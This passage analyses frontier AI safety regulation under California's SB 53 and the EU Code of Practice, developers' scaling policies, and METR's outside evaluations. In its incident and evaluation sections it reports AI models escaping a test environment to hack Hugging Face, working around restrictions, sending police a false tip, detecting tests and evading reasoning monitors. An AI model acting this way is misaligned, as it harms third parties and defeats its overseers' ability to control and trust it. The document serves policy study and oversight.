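Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. This improves verification, but the auditor checks compliance with the law's framework duties, which let the developer set the thresholds. A company could therefore pass by faithfully following a weak framework.

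### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate and secure the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 that explains how to do this. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories to its Safety and Security chapter. Meta did not sign, so it must show that it complies with the Act another way, such as by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and it may receive more requests for information.

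The chapter contains ten commitments. A signatory writes a framework, identifies and analyses each model's systemic risks, decides whether they are acceptable, and applies safety and security measures. It also reports on each model to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these companies), assigns responsibility for risk within the company, reports incidents and keeps records. The framework must describe the company's processes at a high level. METR (2025) interprets these processes as everything from identifying risks to securing the model.

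Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each risk, the company defines its own tiers, which must be measurable and based on what a model can do. At least one must be a tier the model has not reached. If tiers do not suit a risk, the company can define another test of what is acceptable. In either case, it must justify its criteria and leave a safety margin for errors in its evaluations and safeguards. It may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

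The Code combines these self-chosen limits with a few fixed minimums. A company's security must protect against non-state outside attackers and against insiders, including a model trying to copy itself out of the company. Independent evaluators must test each new model unless it qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one. Evaluators need adequate skills, computing power and access to the model, and the Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days.

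Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these developers. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through experts it appoints. If its evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or withdraw the model from the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

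The European and Californian systems also differ in how much information they give officials and the public. In Europe, signatories give the AI Office their full framework and a report on each model, but they have to publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. California requires developers to publish more, and its officials receive less non-public information.

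### One model under both systems

Suppose a company with revenue of $3 billion trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sells it in both places. In its safety framework, the company promises strong safeguards once a model enables novices to complete 50% of a set of laboratory tasks relevant to biological weapons. After a week of testing, novices using the model complete 42% of the tasks, so the company releases it with only its ordinary safeguards.

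In California, the company needed no permission to start training or to choose 50% as its threshold. While its staff use the model internally, the company sends the state periodic summaries of any assessment of the risk from that use. When it releases the model, it publishes a summary of its assessments and their results.

An official who considers 42% too dangerous cannot demand a lower threshold under SB 53. The attorney general could sue if the framework had promised a month of testing, or if the real score was 52% and the company ignored or misreported it. The attorney general could also challenge a materially false claim that the model was safe, but the company would have a defence if the claim was reasonable and made in good faith. SB 53 provides for a financial penalty in these cases but not an order to withdraw the model. A penalty of $1 million is small for a company that spends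 hundreds of millions developing a system, although a court might find several violations.

The company could also raise its threshold to 60% if a better test put the score at 55%. It would have 30 days to publish the change with a justification, which SB 53 does not require any official to accept. The company might release the model during those 30 days, before outsiders learn of the new threshold. The law does not make clear whether the company could rely on a revised framework before publishing it.

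In Europe, the company notifies the Commission that its training run will pass 10^25 operations. The company also gives the AI Office its framework and runs lighter evaluations at points during training it has chosen and justified in advance. The 50% threshold becomes one of its risk tiers, and the company must explain why a model below it is acceptably safe.

This gives officials more grounds to object. If better prompting could add 10 points to the score, the model might reach 52%, so the 8-point gap between the result and the threshold is not a sufficient safety margin. A week of testing is also much shorter than the Code recommends. The company must send its reasoning to the AI Office in a model report by the time of release, with a short extension in some cases. Officials can challenge that reasoning, test the model and require stronger safeguards. The maximum fine on revenue of $3 billion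 would be about $90 million.

But the AI Office does not have to accept the report before release, whereas an offshore operator in Britain cannot run a platform until the regulator accepts its safety case. Officials may therefore discover a problem only after people have started using the model. If the company has published the weights, an order to withdraw the model cannot recover copies that people have already downloaded.

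### What the incident duties would have caught

California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. The European Code allows two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

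The definition of an incident has mattered more than the reporting deadline. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI itself disclosed the incident, but California officials said it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

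SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two, the theft or misuse of a model's weights and loss of control of a model, count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which appears to require more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour. The law names autonomous cyberattacks as a danger, but an attack that hurts no one and does less than $1 billion in damage generally does not have to be reported.

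OpenAI reported the hack to the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Act required this report but may not require one in future cases.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious events that are harder to fit into either system. During evaluations and internal use, Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam. Anthropic considered the impact of these actions minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

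The table applies the Californian and European duties to these two cases and to two imaginary ones.

| Event | Reportable under SB 53? | Reportable under the European Code? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | No, according to the state | Yes |
| Claude sends police a false tip | Almost certainly not | Probably not |
| Thieves copy a frontier model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No | Yes, within five days |
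| A model secretly disables its monitoring during ordinary work | Yes, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Only if it causes a listed harm or a serious security breach |

The false tip might also fall outside SB 53 because the reporting duty covers only frontier models, and Haiku, a smaller Claude model, may fall below the threshold of 10^26 training operations. California encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but does not require it.

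A shorter deadline would not have helped the police either. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that monitors its models badly can report an incident long after it happens and still meet the deadline.

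OpenAI's proposal to amend SB 53 addresses this in part. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. The duty would cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would include the Hugging Face hack but not the false tip, which revealed no secrets.

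A state could require reports of minor events too, as Britain does for oil and gas leaks on offshore platforms. If a model works around a restriction on a harmless website, the incident may show how a more capable model could cause damage elsewhere. Officials would have to sort through more reports. The state would probably also need a confidential reporting system, like the American one for offshore near misses, so that companies keep looking for incidents.

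### California's first year

SB 53 has probably had less effect on what developers publish than on the legal status of their safety frameworks. The legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, although some gave inconsistent or insufficient information. A company that ignores its framework can now face a penalty. Anthropic, which endorsed the law and publishes a framework under it, approved of the flexibility it gives developers in implementing safety measures.

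The public cannot yet tell how many incidents companies have reported. Individual reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymised summary until 1 January 2027. A low number would be hard to interpret, since the definition of a reportable incident leaves out events as serious as the Hugging Face hack.

Before SB 53 took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance. The advocacy group expected enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The OpenAI investigation has broadly followed that pattern. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened it in September 2026, after the company had disclosed the hack, and later served a subpoena for more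 information about model security. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that by 30 September OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations of misaligned activity by its models.

SB 53 protects risk staff who take evidence of a catastrophic danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but it does not list outside evaluators among the protected recipients. Employees who want legal protection would therefore be safer going to the attorney general than to the evaluators their company has hired. Duball cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees over allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One had been the company's contact with METR and Redwood Research, which were reviewing the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI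 said the employees had mishandled sensitive information.

Two assessments from autumn 2026 support the general approach. *Regulating the Frontier*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* calls SB 53 a "critical first step" and a way to produce evidence for later policy. It also says California needs more information about serious incidents and a stronger system for evaluating companies' claims.

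Neither assessment measures whether the law has made an accident less likely, which would be very difficult after one year. One of Carnegie's contributors has since joined Anthropic and another the California Office of Emergency Services, both of which have an interest in the outcome. The second move suggests that the office is acquiring the expertise it needs to read these frameworks.

California has already started to reconsider the law. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies to develop recommendations on independent verification, auditors inside companies, emergency shutdown and broader incident reporting, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

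### Flexible rules and adequate practices

Coglianese and Crum make the theoretical case for laws of this kind. They argue that regulation works by generalising, so it needs fairly stable products whose problems have well-understood causes. AI products range from cancer screening to self-driving cars, differ in their design and data, and keep changing. A regulator who prescribes a design or a test for all of them will often choose badly.

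Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on racial variables in AI models. A model could still discriminate by using postcodes that correlate with race, and the ban could stop developers from finding and correcting the problem. They therefore prefer a "leash" to a "guardrail": the law would require companies to continually monitor and control their systems, without fixing in advance what AI may do. They accept performance tests for narrow uses, such as AI-assisted car brakes, but think such tests are harder to apply to general-purpose models.

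The argument about variety is weaker for catastrophic risks from frontier models than for AI as a whole. The European Code names only four risks that every signatory must assess. Some useful rules also depend little on what a model will be able to do. For example, the Code's security minimum can apply equally to a chatbot and a coding agent.

The argument about change is stronger, and SB 53 provides some evidence for it. Its definition of a critical safety incident is a fixed rule that lawmakers wrote in 2025. Within a year, models had behaved in ways that the definition did not cover but that officials wanted to know about. OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules within weeks of the hack, while the statute stayed the same. But OpenAI already had a duty to maintain and follow a framework when its models escaped, so the flexible part of the law did not prevent the hack either.

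Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that flexibility without a minimum standard lets companies define safety for themselves. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* calls the state laws necessary steps but says they do not guarantee that frameworks are adequate. This is correct for California, as the imaginary company's 50% threshold shows, and Illinois's audit doesn't guarantee adequacy either. New York's new office might demand more through rulemaking, if its power extends that far.

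SB 53 may discourage ambitious promises. A company that promises monthly tests breaks its framework if it misses one, but it would probably have complied if it had promised only to test "when appropriate". Publication puts some pressure on companies that make vague promises, because journalists and rivals can see how little they have promised, but a customer who wants the most capable model may not care.

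The objection is less accurate for the EU, where developers must assess and reduce systemic risks and officials can reject a poor justification. But officials must still decide what safety margin is adequate for a danger that nobody can measure well, which is the difficulty Coglianese and Lazer warned about. Officials can make little use of their legal power to demand adequate safeguards if they lack evidence or technical staff.

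The California investigation could show which weakness matters more. If OpenAI broke its own framework before the hack, the state can already enforce that duty and mainly needs better ways to discover violations. If OpenAI followed its framework and the models escaped anyway, the framework was inadequate, and better verification would not have been enough because SB 53 gave nobody the power to reject it.

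## Capability thresholds in developers' own safety policies

California, New York and Illinois require developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so the effect of these laws depends on what developers commit to in them. Anthropic published one of the earliest frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The policy began as a list of capability thresholds that triggered specific safeguards. It is now closer to a management-based system, in which the company regularly publishes arguments that its models are safe enough. Anthropic made the change largely because it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and because it did not want to stop developing models while competitors continued.

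### If-then commitments

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy addressed risks that did not exist yet by requiring the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a stated capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon (Anthropic, 2026). The policy grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for example, required stronger protection than ASL-2 against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, hoping to specify them once it understood the risks better.

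Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. A model that crossed a capability threshold therefore needed better safeguards, and if Anthropic could not provide them, it had to stop training or deploying the model.

The company also had to notice when a model was approaching a capability threshold. It originally planned to test its models whenever their effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. (Effective compute counts better algorithms as though they were extra operations.) The tests were meant to ensure that a model that passed would need at least six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. The next test would come after a fourfold increase, so the company would have time to react.

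Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it fell short of this plan in the policy's first year. One round of evaluations finished three days late. Some tests omitted basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as prompting it to reason step by step. In one area, the company had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that none of these shortfalls had made its models much less safe. In October 2024 it extended the testing interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer, because nobody could predict a model's future abilities that precisely.

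Both changes had sensible reasons, since rushed tests are less informative and an invented buffer gives false confidence. But Anthropic was relaxing requirements it had failed to meet, and a company cannot relax a threshold set by statute.

### The precautionary step in May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The company could no longer rule out that the model could give people with basic training significant help with chemical or biological weapons, though it had not established that the model could do so. The safeguards included separate AI systems, called classifiers, that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content.

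Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 is good evidence that a voluntary threshold can change what a company does. Anthropic says its safety policy led it to develop more accurate classifiers, and that it introduced the ASL-3 safeguards at a reasonable cost. This is the company's own account, but Anthropic also says that some other developers have since built similar defences.

Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard that month. On 14 May the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard had to stop, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic argued that large numbers of people were more likely to get unguarded access through a universal jailbreak than through a stolen model. The argument is plausible, but two months later the European Code of Practice made protection against insiders part of its fixed minimum.

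### Version 3.0

A developer that is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold can add the safeguards anyway if they are affordable. Anthropic expected safeguards at the higher levels to cost far more. Its announcement cites a RAND report on securing model weights, which describes protection against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

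Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic's own plan is to keep the ASL-3 protections or better ones. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as public targets and not hard commitments. One early goal was to launch ambitious research projects on security. In April, Anthropic announced that it had launched them and replaced the goal with more detailed ones. The later goals will be a better test of the roadmap, because starting a project is easier than securing a model.

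Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal models that pose significant additional risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development should continue. The policy requires an outside review only if a report covers "highly capable" models and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether a report meets these conditions. Since April, a separate trust that helps oversee the company has also been able to request a review.

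Anthropic's policy recommends that every developer whose models pass a capability threshold make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely. For models that could help people with basic training make known weapons, the developer would have to argue that neither using the model nor stealing its weights would make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Such an argument is a safety case, like those that operators of British oil platforms write. Anthropic does not prescribe the tests or safeguards because it cannot say in advance which ones will be right.

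Anthropic's other main reason for promising to delay only in particular circumstances is competition. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument for safety, or until it loses its lead |
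| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| A competitor is close and has weak safeguards | No promise to delay, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause |

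The situation in the last row is probably the most likely in a close race, and it is the one in which the old policy would have required Anthropic to stop. The argument about competition is coherent, but any developer can make it about its rivals, and if they all do, none of them will stop. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Its reasoning supports a law that binds every developer, as the policy itself states. The policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their models and which arguments are adequate.

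### Moving thresholds

Anthropic has also repeatedly rewritten its threshold for AI that automates AI research. Under version 3.0 of its policy, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. This could mean either that AI capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. In April 2026 Anthropic explained that it meant capabilities.

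Anthropic revised the threshold again in July. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times their cost. A model also crosses it if AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they otherwise would, automation is a plausible major cause, and the trend seems likely to speed up further. In Anthropic's example, models in a normal year gain from three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, which is a ninefold increase in effective scale. A year at double speed would bring the gains of an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

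Under the July version, the threshold is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other sources of progress run out, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic reasons that progress would then probably continue at the same rate instead of accelerating. The company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, says in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he takes developers' safety policies seriously but no longer literally. He expects a developer to change a threshold or find a way to ignore it if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it is technically below the threshold. He accepts that developers must sometimes loosen a rule, since otherwise they would never adopt strict ones, but he wants a much higher bar for changing a rule when a model is about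 to cross it. The original purpose of an if-then commitment was to decide the response before there was a product to release.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first version. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework kept the threshold design. A model with "High" capability in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework likewise ties its responses to "critical capability levels". Both companies also took competitors into account. OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind presented its security levels as recommendations for the whole industry.

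### Why the tests give uncertain answers

A capability threshold needs a test that shows whether a model has crossed it. One difficulty is that the result depends on how much computing the tester lets the model use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measured this by giving models larger and larger token budgets. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, about 8% of the tasks in its narrow cybersecurity set were solvable only with at least 10 million tokens. On public software engineering tests, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

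A small token budget affects results most on long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour and billions for a week. One simulated attack on a computer network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If a test stops at 2.5 million tokens, a model will fail the longest tasks even if it is capable of completing them.

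AISI summarises a model's cyber ability as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. For the most advanced models, this was about two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. If a safety policy required stronger safeguards at eight hours, the same model would be well below the threshold at the lower limit and well above it at the higher one, even if both tests were run honestly. A well-funded attacker could also use more tokens than the tester did.

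The error is larger for newer models, which make better use of extra tokens. A developer that keeps its test budget fixed can therefore underestimate both how capable its latest model is and how fast its models are improving. On a set of health questions, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, probably because it could not check its answers as it can with code.

A test also stops being informative once models answer nearly all of it correctly, which researchers call saturation. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. Passing them does not show that the risk is high either, because making a weapon takes practical skill that the tests do not measure. Anthropic supported a large trial with people in a laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such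 trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.

Saturated tests also make judgements more subjective. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research at the time, but said ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Models may also detect that they are being tested, as Volkswagen's software did. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs that the model detected it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This does not mean that the model deliberately underperforms. But as Mowshowitz argues about Anthropic's models, test awareness undermines evaluations most when a model is dangerous, because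 a harmless model has less dangerous behaviour to conceal.

Small testing budgets, poor prompting and deliberate underperformance all make a model look weaker than it is, while training it to do well on popular benchmarks makes it look stronger. A developer can correct for a small budget by spending more, but has no comparable fix for a model that hides an ability.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

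A capability threshold concerns what a model can do. A risk threshold caps the harm that a developer expects from it, after counting the safeguards. For biological weapons, a developer could start with an estimate like this:

extra attacks per year = people who try × share who get past the safeguards × increase in their chance of success

Suppose 100 people a year try to use the model for an attack, 5% get past the safeguards, and the model raises their chance of success by one in 1,000. The result is 0.005 extra successful attacks a year, or one every 200 years. If the risk threshold were one every 100 years, the developer could release the model.

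Developers can meet a risk threshold partly through good safeguards, and the threshold also covers misuse that a capability test leaves out. A very capable model with strong protections might therefore pass when a weaker one with freely downloadable weights fails. Risk is also closer than capability to what the public cares about.

A risk threshold requires much more evidence than a capability threshold, which needs only a reliable test of the model. The developer must also estimate the number of likely attackers, their skill, the strength of the safeguards and the damage an attack would do. Suppose it knows only that 10 to 1,000 people will try each year, that 1% to 20% of them will get past the safeguards, and that the model raises their chance of success by between one in 10,000 and one in 100. The expected number of extra successful attacks then ranges from one in 100,000 years to two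 a year. There is no history of AI-assisted attacks to narrow that range, and a developer that wants to release its model has the same reason to choose low figures as the German banks had.

Anthropic's risk reports estimate overall risk but do not cap it. The company describes risks in words such as "low" and "very low", and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify them. If the risk from the whole industry is high, Anthropic can also argue that its own models add little to that risk, but its board and the oversight trust must then approve the report. A regulator could not enforce a limit defined this way, because "low" has no agreed value and the company itself judges whether the benefits justify the risks.

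### A safety argument for an AI model

The August 2026 risk report illustrates what a developer's argument looks like. One part covers misalignment, which roughly means reasoning inside the model that a fully informed person would find unethical, illegal or contrary to the developer's stated values. As Mowshowitz summarises it, Anthropic divides the risk into misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that appears in many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in a few. For each kind:

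risk = chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

Anthropic then argues that each kind of problem adds little risk. Known problems do limited damage, and a severe problem that appeared in many situations would probably have shown up in testing. With a rarer problem, a model would have to think about its plan repeatedly, and monitoring would probably catch it at least once. Much of this argument depends on the claim that current models are bad at acting or reasoning covertly. Anthropic concludes that these arguments support a rating of "very low" risk, but it rates the risk "low" to allow for mistakes.

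The report concedes that if models have strong covert abilities, many of its other claims fail too. Those abilities could also defeat several layers of protection at once. If three layers each fail one time in ten and their failures are unrelated, all three fail together one time in 1,000. But if there is a 5% chance that models can hide their intentions well enough to defeat all three, the chance of total failure is at least 5%, which is 50 times higher.

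Mowshowitz points out that the evidence against covert abilities comes from evaluations, which a covert model might recognise. He also doubts the claim that Anthropic would notice a serious problem. In one set of evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found this only in a later review prompted by the events at OpenAI. Mowshowitz still agrees that the current risk is probably low, and he credits Anthropic with revealing more than it had to.

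A safety case can leave out the main dangers, as the Nimrod's did, so its value depends on who challenges it. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not support the conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions, and it counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and other evidence since the model's release supported that conclusion. The outside review therefore gave readers grounds to accept a conclusion that seems to have been right but that they could not have established from the report.

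### METR at Anthropic

METR did more than review a document when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team put in the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff at the company between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

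Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark figures come from Anthropic's version of a capability index that combines many tests.

| Basis for the estimate | Pace, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |
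| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Anthropic's index, other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it, and hiring and other factors for the rest. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A researcher who prepares experiments 12 times faster still has to wait for training runs, and many of the experiments will lead nowhere.

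These estimates fall on both sides of Anthropic's threshold for automated research. If the pace of research rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI multiplies it by about 1.7. If the pace rose to 3 instead, it would be 1.4 without AI, and the multiple would be about 2.1. This calculation simplifies the policy's wording, but it shows that a threshold of 2 is within the range of uncertainty even for evaluators with unusual access.

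METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but said those models might plausibly have already crossed its early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public risk report did not show how close the company's estimate of its research speedup was to a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement may have been accurate, but "roughly two" would have been more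 informative.

### What an outsider can verify

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from the assessment, but METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged in a post quoted by Brinsa that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs go faster.

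This reason is hard to dismiss, because publishing a research method that doubles the pace of AI progress could increase the risk that METR was measuring. But if the method is withheld, the public has to trust METR, which has to rely partly on Anthropic's records.

| What someone might want to check | A reader of public documents | METR, with Anthropic's permission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the policy has changed | Yes, because Anthropic publishes each version | Yes |
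| What a released model can do | Largely, by paying for their own tests | Yes |
| What an unreleased model can do | No | Partly, from scores and interviews |
| How much AI speeds up research | No | Roughly |
| How compute is split between safety and capabilities | No | No |
| Whether monitoring catches misbehaving AI agents | No | Partly, by trying to evade it |

METR planned to check the split of compute, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also did not request or receive access to test the unreleased models itself during this assessment. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic was giving METR researchers employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews, which might allow more direct checks in future.

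The last row probably offers the strongest evidence, because an evaluator can attack a safeguard without relying on the company's description of it. METR's *Updates* lists reports on two such exercises, one at Anthropic, published in March 2026, and one at OpenAI, published in October. In each, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past the company's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents. A colleague from Redwood Research took part in the OpenAI exercise. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, though Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

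METR is fairly independent financially, with about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August. It still depends on companies for access, and it acknowledges that it could lose some of that access by criticising their redactions. One team member had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Evaluators can also become targets for theft as they learn more. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

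## The American federal dispute over audits and government-set standards

No federal law requires an American AI developer to accept the kind of outside review that METR carried out at Anthropic. In 2026 the federal government instead made voluntary arrangements with developers, first to examine models before release and later to have private auditors check the companies' controls. Members of Congress and some developers have proposed laws that would go further. The proposals differ mainly over who should judge whether a developer is being careful enough.

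### From Mythos to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to selected organisations instead of the public. No federal rule required this, and another company could have released a similar model publicly.

The government already had some access to unreleased models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic dating from 2024. RTTNews' *U.S. Government Steps Up AI Oversight With New Testing Agreements* says that the department updated these agreements and added new partners, and that the White House was reportedly considering formal vetting.

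President Trump's executive order of 2 June was milder than that. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), it told agencies to set up a voluntary framework for dealing with the developers of "covered frontier models". The aim was to strengthen national cybersecurity by letting officials see certain models before release, according to *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (Wiley, 2026).

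SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reports that officials discussed the framework on 4 August with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The officials had no plans to publish it. Only companies that might take part would learn the details, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Smaller developers objected. In Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), one critic called the result a "licensing regime", and others warned that the government might be deciding who gets a head start.

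Reports that the government had held up some releases made this complaint more serious. A company that waits for an official answer without knowing what standard its model must meet is in much the same position as a licence applicant, even if it took part voluntarily. In September, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition asked the president to release the framework.

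The government has good reason to keep some of the testing process secret. Volkswagen could program its cars to recognise the emissions test because the speed profile was public, and a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model on them. But the emissions limit was also public, and that did no harm. The government could publish which results lead to a delay, who decides and how a company can appeal, while keeping the questions secret.

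### The accord of 29 September

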